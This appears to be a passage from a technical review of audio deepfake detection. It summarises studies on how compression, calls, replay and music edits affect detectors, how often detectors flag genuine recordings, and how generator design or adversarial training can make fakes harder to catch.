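Abdullah and colleagues compressed speech with MP3, AAC or Opus, chosen at random for each clip, at four bitrates. These are equal error rates on ASVspoof 2019:

| Detector | Original | 96,000 bits/s | 48,000 | 24,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R-2B | 0.15% | 0.22% | 0.59% | 4.28% | 15.72% |
| AASIST | 0.83% | 0.91% | 1.01% | 2.30% | 13.13% |
| CLAD | 1.11% | 1.20% | 1.23% | 2.27% | 4.09% |
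| RawNet2 with RawBoost | 3.81% | 3.77% | 3.75% | 3.79% | 4.42% |

Compression at 96,000 bits per second barely affected the detectors. At 12,000, the previously most accurate detector became the least accurate. CLAD learns to represent a clip the same way before and after distortion, and RawBoost adds simulated channel distortion to training clips. Both methods held up well, so the other two detectors lost much of their accuracy because of how they were trained, not because the evidence was gone.

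Neural codecs impaired detection more, and XLS-R-2B's equal error rate averaged 30.23% across seven of them. Its developers had trained it on genuine speech passed through neural codecs and labelled as fake, so it had learned to treat codec traces as a sign of synthesis. Abdullah and colleagues trained their own detector, PCL-NET, to give similar internal representations to a clip and its compressed copy. The version trained on all seven codecs had an average equal error rate of 5.15% on the same compressed speech.

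But PCL-NET was much worse than XLS-R-2B at distinguishing real speech from the output of generators that use neural codecs, with an equal error rate of 31.28% against 3.67%. A detector that ignores codec traces misses one of the best signs that such a generator produced the speech.

Developers can also change the codec. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that detection errors generally rose as bitrate fell, for several codecs and three detectors. At 500 bits per second, the codec DAC raised AASIST's equal error rate to 63.47%, worse than guessing. They then added small trainable parts to DAC and trained them to preserve AASIST's classifications as well as the sound. At the same bitrate, AASIST's error rate fell to 13.66%, and that of RawNet2, which was not used in the training, fell from 25.74% to 13.20%.

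This qualifies the bitrate argument. A detector may need a dense signal to find the evidence, but its verdict is a single bit. Even a very narrow channel can therefore pass the evidence on if its designers make that a priority, though designers of ordinary codecs have no reason to.

Commercial detectors seem to cope well with phone codecs. Selvarajan and colleagues report that ARCAS 290M had an equal error rate of 0.05% on uncompressed speech in ASVspoof 5, 0.13% after the narrowband AMR codec and 0.29% after narrowband Opus. The highest error rate across the 12 conditions was 0.35%, for MP3 followed by Encodec. These are the developer's own measurements on a public dataset. Podonos has made narrowband and wideband phone versions of its 4,524 test clips, but had published no results for them when Selvarajan and colleagues wrote their report.

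### Speech sent through real calling apps

Besides compressing speech with a codec, an internet calling app may suppress noise, cancel echo, adjust the volume and fill in lost data, and outsiders can't see exactly how. For *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) therefore sent real and synthetic speech through seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, and recorded what arrived at the other end. The synthetic speech came from seven text-to-speech and three voice conversion systems.

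They trained the same kind of detector, XLS-R with AASIST, in several ways. These are its equal error rates:

| Training data | Original speech | Speech after a call (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech only | 5.42% | 13.79% |
| Speech after calls only | 9.57% | 8.35% |
| Both | 6.09% | 8.57% |
| Both, matched sound by sound | 4.84% | 6.77% |

A detector trained on original speech did much worse on speech that had passed through a call, with error rates from 6.79% to 20.40% depending on the service. Training on speech from calls recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the calls must have changed many of the traces without destroying them.

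The matched version worked best. Xue and colleagues had noticed that a call greatly changed a detector's internal representation of each brief frame, but had much less effect on the average of these representations over a whole speech sound, such as a vowel. They trained the detector to keep those averages similar before and after the call. Detectors trained on eight existing public collections did far worse, with average error rates of 34% to 50% after a call. Most had also done poorly on the original speech.

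### Playing a fake through a loudspeaker

Re-recording does more damage than calls or ordinary compression in these tests. The loudspeaker and microphone each change the balance of frequencies, and the room adds echo and noise.

Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) built the *EchoFake* collection to measure this. They played genuine and synthetic speech through laptops, tablets, phones and studio loudspeakers in three rooms, and re-recorded it on phones and earbuds. The collection has about 82,000 clips from over 13,000 speakers. The final test includes speakers, generators and devices not in the training data.

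The detector ARCAS 290M caught 99.84% of the fakes in EchoFake before replay and 57.62% after, according to Selvarajan and colleagues. Replay hardly affected genuine speech, 99.37% of which still passed. The equal error rate rose from 0.15% to 16.29%, so a different threshold would catch more of the replayed fakes but also flag many more genuine recordings. Neural Defend, which sells the detector, made these measurements itself. It has little reason to exaggerate its own failures, so the detector probably performs no better after replay than reported.

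An independent test found a similar drop. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025), all six publicly available detectors tested did worse after replay. The test used 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, speech in six languages and four text-to-speech systems. The Fraunhofer institute AISEC led the work, though some of the team were at Resemble AI, which sells voice generation and detection.

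They then trained the best-performing detector design on five different collections. The most successful version's equal error rate rose from 4.7% to 18.2% after replay. It caught every clip from the generator XTTS v2 before replay and 59.4% afterwards. It still passed 97.7% of genuine clips, against 98.3% before, so replay hid fakes without causing many more false alarms.

Noise explains little of this. When Müller and colleagues added artificial noise to the original clips, detection of each generator changed by no more than about 3 percentage points. They suspect echo and the way the equipment colours the sound. To test a defence, they recorded each set-up's *impulse response*, which describes how a sharp click sounds after passing through that loudspeaker, room and microphone. Applying these responses to the training clips cut the error rate on replayed speech from 18.2% to about 11%.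 The defence had an advantage because the responses came from the same set-ups as the test, whereas a detector in real use would have to cope with unknown rooms and equipment.

A genuine caller speaks straight into a phone, so a bank may reasonably treat any replayed voice as suspicious, whether the original speaker was a person or a machine. Zhang and colleagues counted replayed genuine speech as an attack when they scored EchoFake, so their error rates aren't comparable with Neural Defend's.

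*ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed to handle replayed recordings. One part of the network learns to separate human from generated speech, and another learns to separate direct from replayed recordings. The second part also receives CQCCs, hand-designed features from early speech detection, which help it detect changes at high frequencies. On EchoFake's final test, the equal error rate was 3.05%, compared with 11.86% for the detector that Zhang and colleagues had trained and 7.26% for a simpler version of the new one.

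It was much worse at distinguishing replayed human speech from replayed fakes. On the recordings from Müller and colleagues, its F1 score was 40.32% for replayed fakes and 38.31% for replayed genuine speech. He and colleagues also re-recorded about 185,000 synthetic Chinese clips with 90 pairs of devices. After training on part of that collection, the detector correctly labelled 96.95% of replayed fakes from new generators, 83.00% of those from new devices and 73.75% when both were new. Accuracy was lower with new devices than with new generators, perhaps partly because loudspeakers differ in how much they weaken frequencies above 4,000 Hz.

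That bank's policy would not help a journalist checking a leaked recording or a clip filmed from a television. The audio may have been replayed for innocent reasons, and the journalist needs to know only who or what produced the original voice.

### How much evidence is left

These error rates are easier to compare after converting them into clip lengths. The conversion assumes bell-curve scores and the square-root rule from the worked example. The last column gives the length of an unprocessed clip, relative to the original, that would produce the same error rate as the processed clip:

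| Processing and detector | EER before | EER after | Equivalent length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband AMR phone codec, ARCAS 290M | 0.05% | 0.13% | 84% |
| Internet calls, detector of Xue and colleagues trained on original speech | 5.42% | 13.79% | 46% |
| Replay, detector of Müller and colleagues | 4.7% | 18.2% | 29% |
| MP3, AAC or Opus at 12,000 bits/s, XLS-R-2B | 0.15% | 15.72% | 11% |
| Replay on EchoFake, ARCAS 290M | 0.15% | 16.29% | 11% |

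By this measure, replay left ARCAS 290M with about as much evidence as it would get from an original clip one-ninth as long. The conversion is rough, and real detectors gain less from length than the example predicts. The measure also describes each detector, not the audio. RawNet2 with RawBoost kept about 92% of its evidence at 12,000 bits per second, though it started with less.

### What editing does to music detectors

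Songs usually keep a high bitrate, but people edit them more. Liu and colleagues applied several common edits to the AI-generated songs in MUSEBENCH's test set and measured how many each detector misclassified as human-made. The edits included equalisation, which strengthens or weakens a range of frequencies, and loudness normalisation, which sets the volume to a streaming standard.

| Detector | MP3 | OGG | AAC | Equalisation | Pitch or time change | Loudness | Noise |
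|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.9% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 11.3% | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 17.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| ViT | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 19.9% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| SpecTTTra | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| AST | 24.9% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Peak detector | 12.3% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 6.4% | 93.6% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
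| M5 | 15.2% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 26.2% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| RawNet2 | 6.0% | 8.0% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Q-SVM | 32.1% | 33.3% | 24.8% | 32.9% | 31.9% | 31.1% | 36.4% |
| Ircam Amplify | 63.6% | 54.3% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 42.1% | 41.9% | 46.2% |
| Resemble AI | 27.7% | 37.4% | 30.7% | 42.0% | 29.8% | 28.8% | 32.1% |

AST, a spectrogram detector, missed 24.9% of the AI-generated songs after MP3 compression but only 3.5% after AAC compression at the same bitrate (128 kbps). Bitrate therefore can't explain the difference. Four other spectrogram detectors missed less than 1%, so MP3 must have altered something that AST in particular relied on.

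The peak detector still worked after equalisation and changes of loudness, which don't move the peaks. It missed 93.6% of the songs after small changes of pitch or tempo, because each of its weights applies to a fixed frequency. If a song plays 1% faster, a peak at 8,000 Hz moves to 8,080 Hz. In a spectrum with a resolution of 2.7 Hz, that is about 30 steps away from the weight for 8,000 Hz.

Liu and colleagues altered only AI-generated songs, so the table doesn't show how these edits would affect the detection results for genuine music. RawNet2's low figures look less impressive given that it flagged 31.6% of unaltered genuine songs as AI-generated. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) argues that compression, remixing and pitch changes can leave marks that a detector mistakes for synthesis, so it includes edited songs in its tests.

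Other tests found the same weaknesses. Afchar and colleagues reported that their network's performance fell drastically after pitch changes, added white noise or compression to 64,000 bits per second. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same network's accuracy was 1% to 3% after pitch changes. It also describes earlier work by Cros Vila and others, in which reducing songs to 22,050 samples per second changed the verdict on a large share of the AI-generated ones.

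### A detector that searches over speeds

Two of Dugelay's co-authors, Afchar and Hennequin, had helped to develop the peak detector at Deezer, and the new design repairs its most obvious weakness. Changing a song's speed multiplies every frequency by the same factor. At 10% faster, a peak at 6,000 Hz moves up by 600 Hz and one at 9,000 Hz by 900 Hz, so the pattern stretches. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition:

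log(1.1 × f) = log(1.1) + log(f)

Every peak therefore moves the same distance, and the pattern keeps its shape. Dugelay and colleagues divide each octave, a doubling of frequency, into 1,920 steps, so a 10% increase in speed moves every peak by 264 steps.

The detector isolates the song's spectral peaks as the original did, but on this scale. It then slides a learned pattern of weights along the result and records how well the two match at each position:

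z_k = Σ w_f x_(f+k)

Here x is the song's spectrum, w is the pattern of weights and k is the shift. The largest z_k determines how the song is classified, and the value of k where it occurs gives the change of speed. On songs from Suno v5, the estimated speed factor was off by 0.0004 on average, or about 0.04%.

Searching over shifts requires more audio. The training data covered about 2,000 shifts, from roughly 0.7 to 1.4 times the original speed. In the worked example, a detector that searches 2,000 possible patterns needs about two and a half times as much audio as one that starts with the right pattern, but a song is usually long enough.

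For the tests, Dugelay and colleagues used thirty-second excerpts, with 5,000 songs from each generator and 5,000 genuine songs. These are the F1 scores, with both detectors trained on unaltered songs for the first comparison and on songs at altered speeds for the second:

| Generator | Unaltered songs: peak detector | Unaltered songs: speed search | Altered speed: peak detector | Altered speed: speed search |
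|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v3.5 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 78.2% | 98.3% |
| Suno v5 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 67.5% | 98.6% |
| Udio 120 | 99.7% | 99.0% | 84.2% | 85.5% |

The search almost removed the problem for Suno. For Udio, the F1 score barely improved, although the AUROC rose from 0.918 to 0.964. Training on altered songs still mattered. When trained only on unaltered songs, the new detector had an F1 score of 73.2% on Suno v5 at altered speeds, compared with 0.8% for the original peak detector.

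The data-processing inequality explains why such a repair was possible. A speed change moves the evidence but destroys very little of it, apart from any frequencies it pushes out of range. A phone call removes the frequencies above 3,400 Hz, and no similar search could restore them.

Detection is harder when the pitch changes but the duration doesn't. Software usually does this by stretching the song in time and then changing its speed. The speed search can compensate for the second step, but the stretching weakens the peaks. On pitch-shifted songs from Suno v5, the new detector's AUROC was 0.963 but its F1 score was only 27.9%. Most AI songs still scored above most genuine ones, but their scores fell below the threshold. Dugelay and colleagues suggest that a new threshold or training on pitch-shifted songs could help.

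The tests covered only three generators and left out equalisation, dynamic range compression and audio codecs. Like the original, the detector needs retraining for each new generator, which takes under five minutes on a consumer graphics card.

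## Why are genuine recordings flagged as synthetic?

A detector gives every recording a score, even one unlike anything in its training data. Genuine recordings vary too widely in microphone, room, language and production style for any training set to cover them all. King considers it a fundamental difficulty that every speech detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

A longer recording hardly reduces false positives, because differences between microphones and rooms don't average out within one recording. If all genuine recordings had the same statistics, a detector with its threshold halfway between the average genuine and average synthetic scores would flag 0.5% of genuine five-minute songs. With the variation in the earlier microphone example, it flags 31% of them, and 34% of genuine thirty-second excerpts.

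### Music from an unfamiliar collection

Liu and colleagues measured this on 8,672 tracks that people had uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, too early for any AI song generator. The nine research detectors in MUSEBENCH had learned what genuine music sounds like from two other collections. These are the shares of genuine tracks that each detector correctly passed:

| Detector | New tracks from the training collections | Tracks uploaded before 2010 |
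|---|---|---|
| Peak detector | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| AST | 100.0% | 79.8% |
| M5 | 90.1% | 75.8% |
| Q-SVM | 72.6% | 55.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.8% | 43.5% |
| ViT | 99.7% | 40.7% |
| SpecTTTra | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| RawNet2 | 68.4% | 39.6% |
| ResNet18 | 100.0% | 28.4% |

ResNet18 had looked like the best detector in the benchmark, yet it flagged nearly three-quarters of these songs as synthetic. The test doesn't show whether old file formats, home recording or musical style caused these errors.

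Liu and colleagues warn that the peak detector's 94.4% may partly come from a bias towards calling tracks human. The detector catches 97.2% of songs from generators in its training data, so the bias isn't general. But it passes any track that lacks the peaks it learned, even a synthetic one, whereas a one-class detector flags anything unfamiliar, even a genuine recording. If the developer doesn't choose between these errors, the training data determines which is more likely, as seems to have happened with ResNet18.

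The two commercial detectors flagged even ordinary human tracks as synthetic in the main test. Ircam Amplify flagged 9.0% of them and Resemble AI 70.8%.

### Unfamiliar kinds of speech

*Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of genuine speech with the output of 164 speech generators. Each kind was tested against the same fakes, so any difference in error rate came from the genuine recordings. The best of the three detectors tested had an average equal error rate of 1% with news sentences read aloud as the genuine speech, 3% with clean audiobook readings, 12% with celebrity interviews, and 14% with meetings recorded with one distant microphone.

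The meeting recordings allow a closer comparison because the same collection also includes headset recordings. The best detector's error rate was 7% on the headset recordings, half its rate on the distant-microphone recordings. The other two detectors did equally well on both, so distance from the microphone doesn't always matter.

These figures probably understate the problem in practice. Kwok and colleagues calculated each equal error rate with a threshold set separately for each pair of collections, whereas a deployed detector usually applies one threshold to all recordings.

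Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, reanalysed the same results and argue that more training data can't close the gap. They list eight things that vary: devices, rooms, codecs, platform processing, speaking styles, languages, accents and generators. With ten options for each, there are 100 million combinations, and every new codec adds 10 million. They call the shortfall *coverage debt*.

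That count is too pessimistic because it assumes that a detector learns nothing about one combination from another. The Amphion Team's detector did well on many collections after training on random mixtures of noise, echo and compression that covered only a tiny fraction of the combinations. Berisha and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that speech recognition can rely on structure that all speech shares, while a detector relies on small leftover differences that vary from one setting to another. The reversed statistics that Norman and Barrington found on celebrity recordings support this argument, at least for detectors that use broad statistics.

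### Genuine speech that has passed through a neural codec

Genuine calls can carry the very traces that detectors look for, if a neural codec such as Google's Lyra has compressed them.

Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, tested how passing genuine speech through a neural codec affects a detector built from XLS-R and AASIST. They trained the detector on unprocessed genuine speech and on fakes from four generators, three of which used the decoders of Encodec, Mimi and DAC. On test sets with the same fakes, its equal error rate was 10.67% when the genuine clips were unprocessed and 22.06% when they had passed through a neural codec.

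The increase depended on which codec the genuine speech had passed through:

| Codec applied to the genuine speech | Did a generator in the training data use it? | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mimi | Yes | 31.03% |
| Encodec | Yes | 24.50% |
| DAC | Yes | 17.75% |
| XCodec2 | No | 10.92% |

The detector had learned to associate three decoders with fakes, so it performed poorly on genuine speech processed by the same three. XCodec2 barely affected its performance. Learning a generator's decoder trace therefore makes a detector less reliable on genuine speech that has passed through the same decoder.

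An equal error rate doesn't show whether a detector got worse at recognising genuine clips or fakes, so Kim and colleagues compressed only one of the two at a time. Low-bitrate DAC and Encodec caused many errors when applied to genuine clips but few when applied to fakes. In the AASIST detector's internal representation, DAC moved genuine speech close to unprocessed fakes. Another codec, X-Codec, mainly made fakes harder to recognise, so the type of error depends on the codec's design as well as its bitrate.

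In tests by Abdullah and colleagues, XLS-R-2B had learned to treat codec traces as a sign of synthesis. Its equal error rate on the Fake-or-Real collection was 1.01% before compression and averaged 51.2% across seven neural codecs, slightly worse than guessing. Neural Defend counts it as a success when its detector flags genuine speech that has passed through such codecs.

There is less evidence on other kinds of neural processing. *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that speech enhancement, which cleans up noisy recordings, also affects detection. AI mastering should affect detection less if it only adjusts the loudness and the balance of frequencies, since neither adjustment creates spectral peaks. A mastering tool that rebuilt the waveform with a neural decoder would cause the same problem as a codec.

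### What should count as synthetic?

Researchers disagree about how to label such recordings. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CodecFake+*, passed genuine speech through 31 codecs and used the copies as examples of fakes, as Deezer's researchers had done with music. *LJ-Spoof* (2026) labels such copies as genuine, on the grounds that a codec doesn't change what the person said or how they said it.

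Xiao and colleagues added DAC copies of genuine speech to a detector's training data, labelling them genuine in one test and fake in another. With the genuine label, the error rate fell from 22.06% to 13.37% on codec-processed speech and from 10.67% to 7.86% on unprocessed speech. With the fake label, the two rates rose to 30.60% and 15.98%. DAC preserves the original so well that labelling its copies fake probably trained the detector to flag genuine speech as fake.

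Labelling Mimi's copies as genuine roughly halved the error rate on codec-processed speech, but the error rate on CSM, a generator that uses Mimi's decoder, rose from 7.50% to 14.25%.

A recording might be called synthetic because a neural decoder produced the waveform or because no person said the words. A bank or a court usually needs to know whether a person said the words, but much of the strongest evidence in the signal concerns the decoder. The two labels mostly agree as long as few honest callers use neural codecs. If phone networks adopted the decoders that generators use, genuine and synthetic calls would carry the same decoder trace. A detector would then depend on errors in pitch, timing and anything else the generator's earlier stages got wrong, and a dense signal would help much less.

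### Errors that fall on some speakers more than others

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups of speakers. *FairSSD* (2024) trained or reused six detectors, all based on ASVspoof 2019, and tested them on volunteers' recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection. Each comparison varied one trait of the genuine speakers, such as accent, and kept the fakes the same.

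One of the six detectors, which combined wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, had an equal error rate of only 0.23% on ASVspoof 2019. With the threshold from that test, it flagged genuine speech from South Asian women in their twenties 52 percentage points more often than genuine speech from Canadian women of the same age. The gap was 40 points for Australian women. Most of the detectors also made more mistakes on speech from teenagers and people in their sixties.

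The worst results were for people who stutter. The average equal error rate rose from 5.29% on the original test to 36.31% when 21,855 clips of stuttered speech replaced the fluent speech. Depending on which preset threshold was used, the detectors flagged an average of 71% to 87% of the stuttered clips as synthetic.

Stuttering may not explain all of that. The stuttered clips came from podcasts, whereas the original genuine speech came from people reading in an echo-free room, and there was no comparison with fluent speakers from the same podcasts. One detector, a simple statistical model, had flagged every Common Voice clip regardless of speaker, so a change of recording conditions alone can make a detector fail. Either way, the result is the same for someone who stutters and records at home.

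The findings on gender are less consistent. In *FairSSD*, most detectors flagged genuine men more often than genuine women. *DeepFense* (2026) found higher equal error rates for women in all five detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019, and higher rates for men when the same designs were trained on CodecFake, where about 81% of the clips are of women. The paper attributes the reversal to imbalance in the training data. Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because *FairSSD* used the same ASVspoof data and found the opposite bias on different test recordings.

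Language may also affect how often detectors flag genuine speech, but the evidence is mixed. The best detector in the SAFE challenge did badly on genuine Arabic speech, whereas *SCDF* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between languages on genuine speech. Some apparent language effects may come from how people made the recordings.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Even a small false positive rate produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Let π be the share of items that are synthetic, d the share of synthetic items the detector catches, and f the share of genuine items it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

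πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose the detector catches 99% of fakes and flags 1% of genuine clips. For a million items:

| Share that is synthetic | Fakes caught | Genuine items flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 435,600 | 5,600 | 98.7% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |

The first and last rows assume the same detector. The first is close to the situation of a music service such as Deezer, and the last might describe a bank that scans every call.

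For half of the bank's alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%, a tester would have to run the detector on about 30,000 genuine recordings similar to the bank's real calls without a single false alarm.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Another detector with the same error rates and independent mistakes would raise the share of correct alarms from about 1% to about 50%. But two detectors trained on similar data would probably flag many of the same genuine callers, so calling the customer back on a known number is a better second check. Berisha and colleagues recommend using detectors to pick out cases for further checks, not as the sole basis for important decisions.

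The music service is in a better position, but if 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day were 44% of uploads, a 1% false positive rate would still wrongly flag about 1,150 genuine tracks every day. With ResNet18's error rate on the pre-2010 songs, nearly half of all alarms would be wrong. Boisvert (2026) argues in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* that the tools do more harm than good, but whether they do depends heavily on which detector a service uses and what happens to a track after an alarm. The music journalist Ashley King reports in *Human Enough?* (2026) that platforms can treat a detector's estimate as a verdict, even when the estimate is as favourable as "93% human".

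### Real voices and real bands

NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* describes a 2024 test in which reporters sent 84 clips of five to eight seconds to three detection companies. About half were real broadcasts by three NPR reporters, and the rest were clones of the same reporters saying the same words. Pindrop's tool got three clips wrong. AI Voice Detector got 20 wrong when any score of 60% or more counted as AI-generated. The company then changed its rules to count scores from 20% to 80% as inconclusive, which left five errors and 32 clips undecided.

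A third tool, AI or Not, missed most of the clones. After learning which generator NPR had used, the company released a new model that caught most of them but also labelled more of the real voices as AI-generated.

Musicians face the same suspicion from listeners and distributors. *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how the American musician Lee Neitzel asked 210 strangers about a remake of a song first released in 2010. About 10% of the responses mentioned AI, and some of those respondents doubted that Neitzel had made the song.

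In April 2026 the distributor TuneCore questioned whether the metalcore band Zao had used generative AI on its new EP, *Pillars*. The band had released music through TuneCore for more than ten years, but at first it couldn't reach anyone who could explain the decision. It published the recording project to prove that the music was its own. TuneCore's parent company, Believe, had announced that month that it would use detection technology to block music from unlicensed generators, possibly including songs made only partly with AI.

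Zao could answer the accusation because a studio recording leaves behind separate tracks, rejected takes and project files. Someone whose voice is on a disputed phone call usually has only the call.

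## Could a generator leave no detectable trace?

Every detector described so far relies on faults in current generators, and developers could in principle fix all of those faults. How hard that is depends on what the audio has to fool. A scammer may only need to fool a listener. Fooling an existing detector is harder, and fooling every detector that anyone could later build from samples of the generator's output is harder still.

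Generators have come close to fooling listeners. King calls the latest gains in speech naturalness a step change because people may now believe they are hearing a real voice. But software can still detect fakes better than people can. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a study of the voice-cloning system Qwen3-TTS, warns that a clone that convinces a listener may be trivially easy for a machine to detect.

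### Designing out the spectral peaks

The best understood trace, the row of spectral peaks, comes from the zeros that transposed convolutions insert, so a developer can avoid it by choosing a different upsampling layer. The simplest replacement is linear interpolation, which fills the gaps with values on a straight line between neighbours. Suppose such a layer doubles the sampling rate from 12,000 to 24,000. It multiplies the amplitude at each output frequency f by

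cos²(πf / 24,000)

That is zero at 12,000 Hz, so the copied peak disappears. But a 4,000 Hz tone keeps 75% of its amplitude and leaves a copy at 8,000 Hz with the other 25%. The layer replaces a fixed tone with a faint mirror image of the sound. Averaging over a song won't reveal the mirror image, because it moves with the melody, but a detector that compares the upper and lower bands might find it.

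Gu and colleagues use a sharper filter, which in this example would pass nearly everything below 6,000 Hz and block nearly everything above. This leaves the upper half of the spectrum almost empty, so the decoder has to fill it in. Their design starts with noise-like material that it computes from the decoder's input by a fixed rule. They measured how good the result sounds, but not whether a detector could recognise the filled-in part.

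Some decoders predict a spectrum and convert it into a waveform with an inverse Fourier transform, which adds up short overlapping frames. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, worked out where this should leave peaks in speech from the generator CosyVoice2. Its frames start every 4 samples, at 24,000 samples per second, so anything that stays the same from frame to frame repeats 6,000 times a second and produces a peak at 6,000 Hz. An earlier layer also leaves a 2,000 Hz tone, which can reappear at 2 × 6,000 − 2,000 = 10,000 Hz. They found narrow peaks near 6,000 and 10,000 Hz in 200 CosyVoice2 recordings.

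They then built a small detector that measures 23 such predicted frequencies along with more general features of the spectrum. It caught 99.5% of clips from CosyVoice2, which was not in its training data, but only 82.5% of those from Qwen3-TTS. When they left each of seven other generators out of training in turn, the equal error rate on the omitted generator ranged from 0.014% to 6.7%. Peaks predictable from a decoder's design are evidently useful for detection, but no list of them covers every generator.

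### Adding randomness

A decoder that always gives the same output for the same input can produce only a tiny fraction of the waveforms that a microphone could record. Diffusion and flow-matching decoders avoid this limitation by starting from random noise. A decoder that starts with one random number per sample uses 24,000 for each second of 24 kHz audio, so it can render the same description in a practically unlimited number of ways. It could also give breaths and room noise the randomness they have in real recordings.

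Many systems, however, add the randomness earlier. King notes that speech developers mainly use diffusion and flow models to generate a spectrogram, which a separate decoder turns into a waveform. A mel spectrogram with 80 bands and 100 frames per second has 8,000 values per second of speech. If a fixed decoder expands them into 24,000 samples, at most 8,000 of those samples can vary independently. In a real recording, noise makes almost every sample vary slightly on its own.

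Being random is also different from having the right probabilities. A loaded die is unpredictable, but enough rolls will show that it is loaded.

Sun and colleagues say that speech from diffusion models and codec-based language models has fainter low-level faults, which makes acoustic evidence less reliable. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* suggests instead that flow matching may leave traces that detectors trained on older systems miss. A detector can learn an unfamiliar trace from new examples, but detecting a fainter one requires more audio or may be impossible.

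### Training a generator against a detector

Decoders are already trained to fool a second network, which is trained to distinguish their output from genuine audio. If that network could detect every possible difference, the decoder could fool it only by matching genuine audio exactly. Real networks detect only some differences, so the decoder learns to remove those, but this training does not push it to remove the rest.

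An already trained forensic detector can play the same role. Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, report that training a vocoder against one detector raised that detector's equal error rate from 5.8% to 39%. The equal error rate of a second detector, which was not used in the training, rose from 0.85% to 21%. They did not retrain either detector on the new speech, so the experiment only shows that a generator can fool fixed detectors.

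A forger can also make small changes to the finished audio, optimised to mislead a detector. Liu and colleagues included such changes in MUSEBENCH. M5 and RawNet2, the two detectors the changes were optimised against, missed 92.4% and 88.1% of the AI-generated songs. Five detectors that use spectrograms missed only 9.2% to 11.7%. Simple changes of pitch or tempo impaired three of these five more than the optimised changes did.

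The commercial detector Ircam Amplify missed 79.4% of the optimised songs, but it had also missed most songs after ordinary MP3 compression. Its design is secret, so it is hard to tell whether the optimised changes exploited a specific weakness or the detector performs poorly on altered audio in general.

### Newer decoders against older detectors

Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*, tested eight detectors on speech from many generators, one at a time. For the decoders, they turned genuine recordings into mel spectrograms and back into sound, so the copies had the same speakers and words as the originals. All eight detectors had trained only on ASVspoof 2019. These are the lowest equal error rates that they report:

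| Decoder | Type | Lowest equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MelGAN, HiFi-GAN, Parallel WaveGAN | Early, trained against a second network | 0.57% for the easiest |
| DiffWave | Early diffusion | 1.00% |
| SiFi-GAN | Later, trained against a second network | 14.37% |
| Vocos | Inverse Fourier transform | 17.49% |
| RFWave | Later diffusion | 23.58% |
| BigVGAN | Later, trained against a second network | 25.92% |

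These detectors have much more trouble with the newer decoders, whatever their type. BigVGAN was the hardest to detect, although it still uses transposed convolutions, and Vocos, which doesn't use them, was easier. A decoder that avoids the best-known trace, the one left by transposed convolutions, is therefore not necessarily harder to detect.

Mao and colleagues also tested complete text-to-speech systems, including three that use HiFi-GAN as their decoder. One detector had an equal error rate of 2.58% on FastSpeech2 and 44.34% on Grad-TTS. Another had 26.72% on FastSpeech2 and 2.31% on Grad-TTS. Both systems left strong evidence, but each detector found it in only one of them. The third system, Matcha-TTS, uses flow matching, and the lowest equal error rate any detector achieved on it was 24.29%. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing detectors on many datasets, also found widely varying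 results on diffusion and flow-matching speech.

A high error rate on a new generator doesn't show which part of the generator has improved. Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, separated the effects of the parts using F5-TTS, which generates a mel spectrogram by flow matching and passes it to a vocoder, either BigVGAN or Vocos. They tested a detector built on XLS-R on audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. Its equal error rate was 38.0% on genuine speech that had only been passed through BigVGAN, not far from the 50% expected from guessing, and 12.0% on genuine speech passed through Vocos. It was 15.5% when F5-TTS generated the spectrogram and BigVGAN generated the waveform.

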